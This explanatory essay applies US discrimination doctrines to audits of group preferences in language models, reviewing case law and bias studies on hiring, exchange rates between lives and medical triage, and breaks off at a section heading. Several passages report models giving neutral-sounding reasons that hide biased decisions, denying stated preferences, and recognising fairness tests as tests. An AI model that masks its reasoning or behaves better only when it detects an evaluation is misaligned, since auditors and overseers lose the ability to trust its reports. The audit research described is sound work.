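# Disparate treatment and disparate impact as frameworks for auditing group preferences in AI models

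## What do the two doctrines require, and what does an audit of group preferences examine?

Disparate treatment and disparate impact are the two main kinds of discrimination in United States civil rights law. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait, such as race or sex, and lawyers usually call it intentional discrimination. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that burdens one protected group more than others and lacks an adequate justification. A person who sues over disparate impact does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Courts developed both doctrines for human decision-makers such as employers and landlords.

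Many of those decision-makers now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that companies use them in recruitment to write job descriptions, screen candidates, match people to jobs and answer applicants' questions. An audit of such a model may find a group preference, a consistent tendency to favour one group over another in decisions, ratings or stated choices. The two doctrines could help classify these findings and work out who should answer for them.

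### Disparate treatment

*Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* is the main federal statute on discrimination at work, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it. It applies to employers with 15 or more employees, to employment agencies and to unions, and it protects five traits: race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Section 703(a)(1) forbids employers from refusing to hire, dismissing or otherwise discriminating against a person "because of" one of those traits.

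Those two words require the claimant to connect the worse treatment to the trait. The statute does not cover bad treatment with another cause, however unfair. Brookings, in *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination*, gives the example of an employer who accepts applications from anyone but hires only white applicants. The employer need not announce the policy or feel any hostility. A manager who keeps women off the night shift out of concern for their safety has still treated them worse because of their sex.

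The trait also does not have to be the only reason for the decision. Under section 703(m), which Congress added in 1991, a claimant establishes an unlawful practice by showing that the trait was "a motivating factor". An employer who weighs experience, references and race has therefore broken the law, even though experience and references are proper considerations.

### Disparate impact

Section 703(a)(2) has broader wording. It forbids employers to "limit, segregate, or classify" workers or applicants in any way that would "deprive or tend to deprive" a person of opportunities because of a protected trait. The Supreme Court based the disparate impact doctrine on this provision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971).

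The case came from a power station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 Duke Power let Black employees work only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four departments. The company dropped that rule that year but then required a high-school diploma to transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests to work outside Labor. It later let existing employees without a diploma qualify for a transfer by passing two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension.

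None of these rules mentioned race, and the lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind them, but their effects were very unequal. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a battery of tests that included the two used at Duke Power. The company had adopted its requirements without studying whether they predicted good work. A vice president testified that the company thought the requirements would raise the general quality of the workforce. White employees without diplomas who had been hired before the diploma rule continued to perform well and earn promotions.

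All eight participating justices ruled for the Black employees. They held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that an employer's good intentions do not excuse a requirement that shuts out a protected group and is unrelated to the job. The Court required the employer to show that the requirement had a manifest relationship to the work. It did not order equal results. The Court explained that Congress had not told employers to prefer a less qualified applicant because of minority origins, and that employers may keep using tests that measure fitness for the job.

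For the next twenty years the doctrine rested on the Court's reading of the statute. Then in 1989, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, the Court itself made such claims harder to win. Congress responded with the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, which states that *Wards Cove* had weakened civil rights protection and that one purpose of the new act was to codify the concepts of "business necessity" and "job related" from *Griggs*. The result is section 703(k) of Title VII, which sets the order of proof:

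1. The claimant demonstrates that the employer uses a particular employment practice and that this practice causes a disparate impact. If the claimant shows that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice.
2. The employer then has to demonstrate that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and loses if it cannot.
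3. The claimant can also win by pointing to an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt.

"Demonstrates" is a defined term in the statute. The party in question has to produce the evidence and also persuade the court.

Brookings illustrates the sequence with a warehouse that hires only people who can lift 50 pounds. The rule applies to everyone, but a rejected female applicant shows that it disqualifies women far more often than men. The employer answers that its staff move heavy boxes all day. She replies that most packages weigh under 25 pounds, or that machines could lift them. If she is right, the warehouse either does not need the rule or could use a lower limit that excludes fewer women.

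Business necessity can excuse a disparate impact, but section 703(k)(2) bars it as a defence to intentional discrimination. The standing of disparate impact is in dispute. The Justice Department announced in June 2026 that it considers the EEOC's guidelines on the doctrine unconstitutional, although the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the department's opinion does not amend Title VII or end private claims.

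### How a language model comes by its dispositions

Duke Power's managers chose the diploma rule, but a language model's habits are much harder to trace to their source because several groups of people shape them at different times.

The model's developer first trains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of human writing. The model learns the associations in that writing, including those between names, groups and occupations, without anyone having to program them in. Brookings describes an older, simpler system at Amazon that learned from ten years of résumés and then marked down applicants whose résumés mentioned a women's college or a women's sports team.

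Post-training comes next and shapes the model's manner and values. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. Companies also use written principles to train models. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the character and values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar document for the models behind ChatGPT.

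Both companies admit that training does not reliably produce what the documents describe. OpenAI calls its document partly a target, and warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Askell and Carlsmith write that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. An argument about blame therefore cannot rest on the written principles alone, because a group preference might come from something the company wanted, from the raw training text, or from a side effect of unrelated training.

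The last influence, which comes after training, is the system prompt: standing instructions that a business writes for its product and that the model receives before any request. OpenAI ranks sources of instructions, with its own firm rules first. Within those rules, its business customers and their users can change many defaults, so the same model can behave differently in two products.

This arrangement creates three roles. The developer trains the model. The vendor builds a product on it, such as a hiring tool, and typically writes the system prompt. The deployer is the organisation that uses the product to make decisions about people. One company may fill two or all three of these roles. The companies' own terms differ from these. OpenAI calls the businesses that build on its models "developers", and Anthropic calls them "operators".

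### Three kinds of audit evidence

In a paired test, the auditor gives the model two inputs that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually a name, and compares the answers. Social scientists had long used this design to test human employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used an existing version of the test with language models in place of employers. They ran 24,024 paired postings with names that signal race through each of 14 models, and 48,048 with names that signal gender through each of 13.

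This kind of evidence most resembles proof of disparate treatment. Claimants often make their case by finding someone in a similar situation, but without the protected trait, whom the employer treated better. Real comparisons are messy because no two employees have the same record, but an auditor can construct a nearly perfect one. In a guide to discrimination law for machine-learning researchers, the Stanford AI Lab treats inputs that differ only in a protected trait or a strong proxy for it (a neutral feature that correlates with the trait) as a way to supply this evidence. The match is not exact when the inputs differ by name, because a name can also suggest a person's age or social class.

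To compare outcomes, the auditor takes a pool of applicants, real or realistic, has the model decide on all of them, and calculates each group's selection rate. The usual summary is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Regulators already rely on such figures. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites the federal four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates across protected groups, and a New York City law that requires audits of certain hiring tools to report impact ratios.

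An audit that compares outcomes between groups in an applicant pool resembles the first step of a disparate-impact claim, where the claimant shows that a practice burdens one group more than another. Applicants in the pool differ in many ways besides their group, so the model might be reacting to qualifications, gaps in employment, writing style or the name itself. *PopResume* (2026) notes in its summary of the law that a disparity in outcomes does not establish its cause.

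In a stated-preference test, the auditor asks the model to choose between outcomes for different groups instead of evaluating applicants. The auditor repeats the question many times with varying numbers and infers how much the model values each outcome. Suppose the model is equally likely to choose giving a medical treatment to 10 people from one group or to 15 people from another. Its choices then treat 1.5 people from the second group as equal to one from the first. This ratio is called an exchange rate, which is the number of units of a good for one group that the model's choices treat as equal to one unit for another.

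Such answers look like evidence of motive, so they are closest to disparate treatment. The Stanford AI Lab lists a respondent's own statements of bias against a protected group among the direct evidence a claimant can use. A manager's statement that one worker from group A was worth one and a half from group B would be such evidence. But the resemblance is weaker than for a paired test. The respondent in a lawsuit is a company or other organisation, not a model. Title VII also deals with decisions such as hiring, pay and dismissal, and a model's answer to a hypothetical question is not such a decision. Someone would still have to show that the preference carries over into decisions about real people.

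### A résumé screener, and the missing person

A hypothetical case illustrates the difference between the first two kinds of evidence. An employer, the deployer, buys a résumé-screening tool that a vendor built on a developer's language model. The tool selects 100 of 500 applicants from group A and 75 of 500 from group B.

An auditor then runs a separate paired test on 1,000 résumés. Each goes through the tool twice with the same text, once under a name typical of group A and once under a name typical of group B. Swapping the name changes the decision on 95 résumés. The tool selects 60 of these only under the group A name and 35 only under the group B name.

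A court ruling on this tool would need to know what some person or firm did and why, but the auditor has observed only what a model did. The audit therefore lacks the reason, which a disparate treatment claim requires. Brookings argues that machines are not capable of intent, so claims of intentional discrimination will often fail against AI systems. A court could look for a human being's intent instead, but it would have to decide whose. *Harvard Law Review*'s chapter *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025) raises this difficulty about the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which the Supreme Court reads as barring only intentional discrimination. The relevant intent might be that of the many people whose decisions make up the training data, the developers who selected the data and tested the system, or the users.

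A disparate impact claim requires evidence of more than outcomes. It looks easier because, according to the same chapter, an AI system's outcomes are readily visible even where its intent is not. But section 703(k) requires a respondent who "uses a particular employment practice", and the rest of the claim concerns the job, the employer's needs and the alternatives open to the employer. An auditor who has only the tool's 1,000 decisions on applicants and the 2,000 from the paired test has no evidence on any of those points.

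## What group preferences have audits found in language models?

The most extreme figures come from stated-preference tests, in which some models' choices imply that one life from one group is worth ten or twenty from another. Paired tests of hiring, lending and medical decisions have mostly found much smaller gaps, and two large tests from autumn 2026 found almost none distinguishable from chance. The racial gaps in recent models mostly favour Black applicants, whereas studies of human employers found the reverse.

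### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked whether a model's choices are consistent enough to fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. They derived exchange rates in five steps:

1. They wrote a set of outcomes, each a quantity of one good, such as a number of lives from a particular country.
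2. They showed the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer with one letter. They put the outcomes in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.
3. They fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². It predicts that the language model will choose outcome x over outcome y with probability Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages differ by 0.5 and the variances add up to 1, the prediction is 69%.
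4. For each good, they fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utilities of different quantities N. The slope a shows how fast utility rises with the number of lives, and b is the utility of a single life. They left out any good whose utilities did not fit such a curve well.
5. They calculated how much of one good has the same utility as a given amount of another.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, assigned about ten American lives the same utility as one Japanese life. It also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American lives. In a test on religion, about ten Christian lives had the same utility as one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly.

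The last two steps can turn a modest difference in utility into a large ratio. Suppose two groups have the same slope a, and one life from the first group has a utility 0.5 higher than one life from the second. The exchange rate is then e^(0.5/a), which is 2.7 to one with a slope of 0.5 and 7.4 to one with a slope of 0.25. In both cases, if the variances add to 1, the model would pick the first group in only 69% of choices between equal numbers of lives. A high exchange rate can come from a mild preference between groups combined with a weak response to the number of lives.

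*LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, applied a similar method to newer models and more traits. In its choices, Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated one Black life as equal to eight white lives, and one South Asian life as equal to 18 white lives. GPT-5 gave almost equal weight to the lives of every racial group except white people, whose lives it gave a twentieth as much weight. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 closely resembled GPT-5. Only Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave roughly equal weight to lives across both race and sex.

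The ratios for sex were smaller. Arctotherium found that all the models preferred saving women to saving men. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a man about two-thirds as highly as a woman, and GPT-5 Mini favoured women by 4.35 to one. The direction of the preference on immigration varied between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued undocumented immigrants more than 40 times as highly as native-born Americans, while DeepSeek V3.1 valued native-born Americans 6.5 times as highly as immigrants in general.

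The Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika and several co-authors work, has since extended the method to models from 2026. *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika et al., 2026) ranks people, companies and countries from thousands of forced choices by models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. For countries, the models choose whose growing influence they would welcome and which country they trust more to be a force for good. Either choice could reflect a view of a government's conduct, so the country rankings do not update the exchange rates between lives.

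### Forced choices and neutral answers

Mazeika and colleagues offer evidence that the choices behind these figures are not random. They tested 23 models on 500 general outcomes and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. GPT-4o's utilities also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options. But all these variations still forced the model to choose between two outcomes.

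Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, removed that restriction. They had GPT-4o compare lives from every pair of countries in the exchange-rate experiment, using two scales. On the four-point scale, the model had to lean one way or the other, and some countries again scored higher than others. On the five-point scale, which had a neutral midpoint, it answered "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries got the same score. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings rather than fitting utilities, so their forced-choice results reproduce the unequal ranking but not the ratios.

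They found similar instability in a hiring exercise, in which five models compared cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models to give reasons before rating the letters significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions. Changing the model's role, such as from hiring manager to career coach, also changed the results on three of the six. Cultural values are not protected traits, but audits of group preferences use the same kinds of questions and require the same choices about format.

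GPT-4o may still have a group preference despite its neutral answers. A model with no preference should split its forced choices evenly once the auditor averages over both orders of the options, and GPT-4o did not. The neutral answers may also reflect its training, since its developer trained it to give acceptable answers, and "no preference" is the acceptable answer to a question about whose life matters more. They do make the ratios a weaker measure of the preference's strength, because a ratio of ten to one suggests a preference that should persist when the model is offered a middle option.

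The wording of the original question is also a problem. It asks which of two states of the world the model would prefer, without stating that choosing the people in option A means letting the people in option B die. A model could answer as if it were choosing between two pieces of good news, and might pick the more surprising one. An auditor could learn little from that choice about how the model would divide a scarce treatment between two patients.

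### Paired tests of hiring decisions

In a paired test, a language model makes a decision instead of stating a preference, and researchers can compare the result with what human employers do. Gao and colleagues based their study on one of human employers, in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with distinctively white names than for those with distinctively Black names.

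Early tests of language models produced conflicting results. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) changed the race and gender of the people in short scenarios about hiring, credit and other decisions. They found favouritism towards women and minorities, as did Gaebler and colleagues (2024). Other studies with the same one-at-a-time design found penalties against minority applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, point out that these studies differed simultaneously in their models, applications, signals of group membership and measures, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause of the conflicting results.

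Gao and colleagues used the same design to test models of different ages and found that the direction of the gap changed. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. The two names in a pair got different decisions in 1,396 cases, and the white name got the favourable decision in 953 of them. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. The two smallest of the nine gaps were not significant after correction for the number of models tested.

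Gender followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training explain the reversal. The timing fits this explanation, but they compared finished models and did not vary the training.

Other researchers have also found preferences for female candidates. Rozado (2025) tested 22 models across 70 professions, and *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that nearly all of them consistently preferred women. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception in *FAIRE* (2025), an audit in which models ranked male and female versions of résumés. It gave men an average rank of 1.11 and women 1.89, where 1 is the top place, while GPT-4o-mini gave women 1.25 and men 1.75.

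These tests used fairly bare prompts, with less information than a real employer would give the model. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how much the added information matters. They first found little bias with simple hiring prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate. They then added details such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some versions, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

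Large gaps then appeared in models that had looked fair, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the prompts still contained the anti-discrimination instructions. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models gave neutral-sounding reasons for their decisions, so an auditor who read only those explanations would have missed the bias.

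Karvonen and Marks also tested anonymous résumés, removing the usual signals of race and adding membership in an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly white university, such as Georgetown or Emory. Gaps appeared here too. A college's name can also indicate prestige and region, but editing the models' internal representations of race reduced the gaps, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause.

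Some models lean the other way. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. They stated each candidate's race or gender outright and varied the wording of the job advertisement. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white candidates by a large amount. The same model may therefore treat a group differently depending on the advertisement's wording.

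### The small and null results of autumn 2026

Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, two from Chinese companies (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three from American ones (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra). The requests concerned job applications, credit files and emergency patients, with 12 base profiles for each. Every profile appeared under 40 names that signalled race and sex. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked candidates in groups of four.

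The researchers planned 36 comparisons in advance, covering four group contrasts in three areas with three question formats. With that many comparisons, one or two are likely to look significant by chance, so the researchers applied a stricter standard to the whole set, and no comparison met it. In hiring, the gap between Black and white names in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. Black names were rated 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, but this difference did not meet the stricter standard.

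A null result is only informative if the test could have found a real effect. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. They later collected more hiring data, which ruled out a ranking penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places. In lending and triage, the ranking tests were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

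An audit of medical decisions had similar results. Clinicians give minority patients less pain treatment than white patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether models do the same. Their main panel had 17 models, some run with different settings, for a total of 24 configurations. They used six acute pain cases they had prepared and 50 written by clinicians. Each case appeared under eight identities (four races by two sexes) and either stated the patient's race and sex or only implied them through a name.

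None of the panel's 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Pain ratings were equivalent across groups to within one point on a 0-to-10 scale. The opioid results are less reassuring, since a smaller first study of four models could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. When Young and Matthews applied the correction to each model separately, a few differences remained significant, and these favoured Black patients. Earlier researchers had found significant differences between groups when they gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 cases from the same clinician-written collection.

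Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested writing style, a subtler signal than a name. Priest had language models rewrite real complaints about American financial companies, each in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. The models were told to keep every fact. Three systems, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

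Complaints that sounded older, college-educated or higher-class did slightly better. On the 1,000 complaints that Priest held out for the final test, every gap in the rate of monetary awards was within half a percentage point. But according to the prompt given to the systems, only about 3% of complaints had historically ended in such an award, so a half-point gap is proportionally larger than it would be in hiring. Class and education are not protected traits under Title VII, although writing style could act as a proxy for a trait that is.

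These results suggest that leading models in use in 2026 treat groups almost equally on average when a short prompt signals race or sex through a name, and that the remaining gaps tend to favour women and Black people. Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal, so the evidence does not show how the same models behave with the company details and tight selection limits that produced the large gaps Karvonen and Marks found.

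An average over several models can also hide a gap in one of them. Qwen3.5-397B was one of the five models in Vohra and Ravikiran's pooled result, but in the audit by Gao and colleagues it favoured Black names by 1.04 points. An employer normally uses one model with one set of instructions, so the pooled figure is weak evidence about that employer's tool. Results can vary widely between configurations. In the pain study, the same white male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% of one configuration's responses and 93% of another's.

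### How an audit can mislead

The order of the options affects many models' answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick whichever option was A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. They interpret this as a way for a model to express indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns this tendency into an even split. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the candidate at the top of the list gained 0.11 places, about as large as any effect they measured for race or sex. An auditor who always put the white applicant first would record this order effect as racial bias. An employer's software could create a real disparity if it listed applicants in an order that correlated with their group.

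Rating applicants one at a time can also give a different result from comparing them side by side. Lukk (2026) had models allocate charitable aid and found that they favoured minority applicants in separate ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. In *FAIRE*, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave women's résumés slightly better scores than men's but ranked men higher in direct comparisons. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it. However, their rankings allowed ties, and they accept that forcing a strict order may cause part of the reversal. That would be the same problem Khan and colleagues found with forced choices between countries.

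Each name has its own associations, so if an audit represents Black men with a single name and the model scores that name badly, the auditor cannot tell whether the cause is race or the particular name. Young and Matthews used two names for each group to reduce this risk, and Vohra and Ravikiran used five for each combination of race and sex. Using more names does not remove associations that all the names in a set share, such as social class.

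Averages can also hide differences within a group. *Linguistic Triggers* cites an audit by An and colleagues (2025) with more than 360,000 randomised résumés, in which models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. In an audit of race alone, these effects could have partly cancelled out.

Even a carefully designed audit can give misleading results when the auditor analyses only part of the data. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for a subset of the hiring tests, and Black names then appeared to score 0.32 points lower. But in that subset, the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

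Models can also make different decisions when given the same prompt more than once. Young and Matthews cite a study in which one clinical AI agent took a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs of the same prompt. In Priest's tests, two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, and most of the variation was unrelated to the writer's apparent background. The hypothetical résumé screener from the previous section changed its decision on 95 of 1,000 résumés when the name was changed, but some of those decisions might have changed on a second run with the same name. The evidence of a group preference is the imbalance between the 60 decisions that changed in one direction and the 35 that changed in the other.

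A harder problem is that a model may recognise four identical résumés with different names as a fairness test and behave better than it would in actual use. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what such requests were for, the models described a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases without any hint. The models also ranked the four candidates equally every time.

The models may have given these ties because the applications were the same, rather than to hide a preference. When the four candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models also ranked them equally every time and described a fairness test just as often. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on disguised rankings, in which the candidates also differed in quality. Only 2% of the models' open answers identified these as fairness tests, and the rankings still showed no detectable racial gap. When the question offered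 a list of possible purposes, the models identified 70% of the disguised rankings as fairness tests, but they also identified 74% of rankings with no demographic contrast that way, so the list itself seems to have suggested the answer.

Finally, some audits search for disparities and keep only the cases where they find one. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* presents 506 scenarios in which AI agents with different demographic personas made significantly different choices. The researchers discarded scenarios without a clear difference and could try again up to three times. They acknowledge that the collection shows where bias can appear but does not estimate how often it does.

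### Do stated preferences predict decisions?

Three models appear in both Arctotherium's exchange rates and the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison.

| Model | White lives equal to one Black life (Arctotherium) | Hiring gap in favour of Black names (Gao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 0.70 percentage points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | close to GPT-5's figure of 20 | 0.37 percentage points |
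| DeepSeek V3.1 | close to GPT-5's figure of 20 | 1.04 percentage points |

The direction matches in all three cases, but the exchange rates do not indicate the size of the hiring gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated about 20 white lives as equal to one Black life, but its hiring gap against white applicants was only about a third of a percentage point and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of models. DeepSeek had a similar exchange rate, but its hiring gap was almost three times as large.

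Three models are too few to establish even the match in direction, since most recent models lean the same way on both tests. Besides asking different types of question, the tests also give the model different information. The exchange-rate prompts name the group and provide nothing else to consider, whereas a résumé only hints at race and contains much relevant information. A preference that decides a comparison when the model has nothing else to consider may therefore rarely change the outcome for a résumé.

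Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that utilities carry over to other answers. They asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum, and the largest models' answers matched the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But choosing a painting to save is hypothetical and doesn't involve hiring. After adding realistic details, Karvonen and Marks found much larger gaps than Gao and colleagues did for the same Gemini 2.5 Flash model family, so the employer's prompt may matter more than the model's stated preferences about the value of lives. To use a stated preference as evidence about hiring, an auditor would need to test the same version of the model on hiring decisions with the employer's actual prompt.

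## When does a difference in a model's answers count as disparate treatment?

A difference in a model's answers comes closest to disparate treatment when changing only a protected trait changes what happens to a person. American courts also require intent, though not a wish to do harm.

### Intent without malice

In the 1970s the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required female employees to make larger pension contributions than male employees, because women live longer on average and their pensions therefore cost more. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII. The generalisation about women was accurate, but many women die sooner than the average man, and the department charged each woman according to her sex.

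A protective motive did not help the employer in the Supreme Court case *UAW v. Johnson Controls, Inc.* (1991). The company made batteries, which exposed workers to lead, and lead can harm a fetus. After several employees became pregnant with high levels of lead in their blood, the company barred women from jobs with lead exposure unless they had medical proof of infertility. Men could still choose to take those jobs, despite evidence that lead harms male fertility too. The Court held that whether an explicit rule is disparate treatment "does not depend on why the employer discriminates". The company therefore could not rely on business necessity and had to show that sex was a genuine qualification for the job, a much stricter test that it failed.

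These cases cover the most obvious kind of discrimination by AI, such as when an employer's system prompt tells a model to add points for women or to prefer men for warehouse work. Such a prompt is an explicit rule, and a good motive does not make it neutral. Under *Manhart*, the employer also cannot defend the rule by showing that the generalisation behind it is true.

But in both cases managers had written the rule down. In most audits of language models, nobody tells the model to consider race or sex, and Karvonen and Marks found large gaps between groups even when they told the model not to.

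### But-for causes and motivating factors

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court considered employers who fired workers for being gay or transgender. It read "because of" in Title VII as the ordinary legal test of but-for causation, under which a trait is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it. A court applies this test by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. An outcome can have several but-for causes, so an employer cannot avoid liability by pointing to another one.

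A paired test carries out this procedure literally. In the hypothetical résumé screener, 60 of 1,000 résumés passed only under the group A name and 35 only under the group B name. Each of the 60 looks like a case in which an applicant from group B would have passed but for their group.

Some of these reversals may be random, which complicates this reading. Suppose that all 35 reversals in favour of group B were random, and that random reversals are equally common in both directions. Then about 35 of the 60 reversals against group B would also be random, and the name would account for only the other 25. A group B applicant who knew only that her résumé was among the 60 would have a 42% chance of being one of the 25. That would not be enough for a civil claim, because claimants have to show that their account is more likely than not. An auditor could get stronger evidence by running her résumé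 many times under each name. If it passed 90 times in 100 under one name and 20 times in 100 under the other, chance would not plausibly explain the difference.

The "motivating factor" provision that Congress wrote in 1991 sets a lower threshold, because the trait need not have changed the result. It followed *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), a case about an accountant whose firm denied her promotion to partner. Starr and Strauss recount that the firm held her aggressiveness against her and that she was advised to be more feminine. Four justices concluded that her sex had played a motivating part in the decision, even though the firm had other reasons. Under the 1991 provision, if the employer proves it would have made the same decision anyway, the claimant still wins, but the court cannot award damages or order the employer to hire her.

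In a paired test, this provision applies to differences in score that don't change the decision. If the pass mark is 75 and the tool gives a résumé 71 points under one name and 68 under the other, the applicant fails either way. The name is therefore not a but-for cause of her rejection, but she could argue that it was a factor. An auditor who records only whether each résumé passed would miss the difference in scores.

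Disparate treatment still requires intent under either test. With a human decision-maker, cause and intent usually occur together, because a name on a résumé can sway a manager only through what the manager thinks of it. With a model, the name can change the outcome without any person having considered the applicant's race or known that the tool's output depended on it.

### The McDonnell Douglas order of proof

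Few employers announce that they discriminate, so most claimants rely on circumstantial evidence. Courts usually organise it in three steps, which come from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) and which the Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) restated:

1. The claimant makes a prima facie case, with enough evidence to support an inference of a discriminatory motive. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026), a briefing for Congress, lists four elements: the claimant had a protected trait, suffered an adverse decision, was qualified, and saw someone without the trait receive better treatment.
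2. The employer states a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason for the decision.
3. The claimant gets a chance to show that this reason is a pretext. She can persuade the court that a discriminatory reason more likely motivated the employer, or that the employer's explanation does not deserve belief.

Most claimants complete the first step easily. In the second, the employer must give a reason but does not have to prove it. Although lawyers call the framework "burden-shifting", the claimant always has the burden of persuading the court that the employer discriminated on purpose.

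Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for Ohio's youth prison system. In 2019 she applied for a management post, which went to a lesbian woman. Her supervisors then demoted her and gave her old job to a gay man. The lower courts dismissed her claim because she belonged to a majority group and had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. Five federal appeals courts had similar rules. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected them, because Title VII protects "any individual" and does not distinguish between majority and minority claimants.

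The ruling matters for AI because recent models that show a gap mostly favour Black and female applicants, so many of the people whose claims a paired test would support are white or male. Under the old rule, such claimants typically needed statistics showing a pattern of discrimination against the majority, or evidence that a member of the favoured minority had made the decision. They could not have shown the latter about a model, which has no race or sex. A white applicant's paired test now has to meet the same standard as a Black applicant's.

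Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote in *Ames* that the framework has no basis in the text of Title VII and does not account for employers with mixed motives. He added that lower courts are free to proceed without it. The Court has so far declined to reconsider the framework, most recently in October 2026, when it refused a case inviting it to do so, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*. Courts designed the framework for people who could not rerun the decision, so a claimant with a well-run paired test of the employer's own tool may have little need for it.

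### The three steps when a model decided

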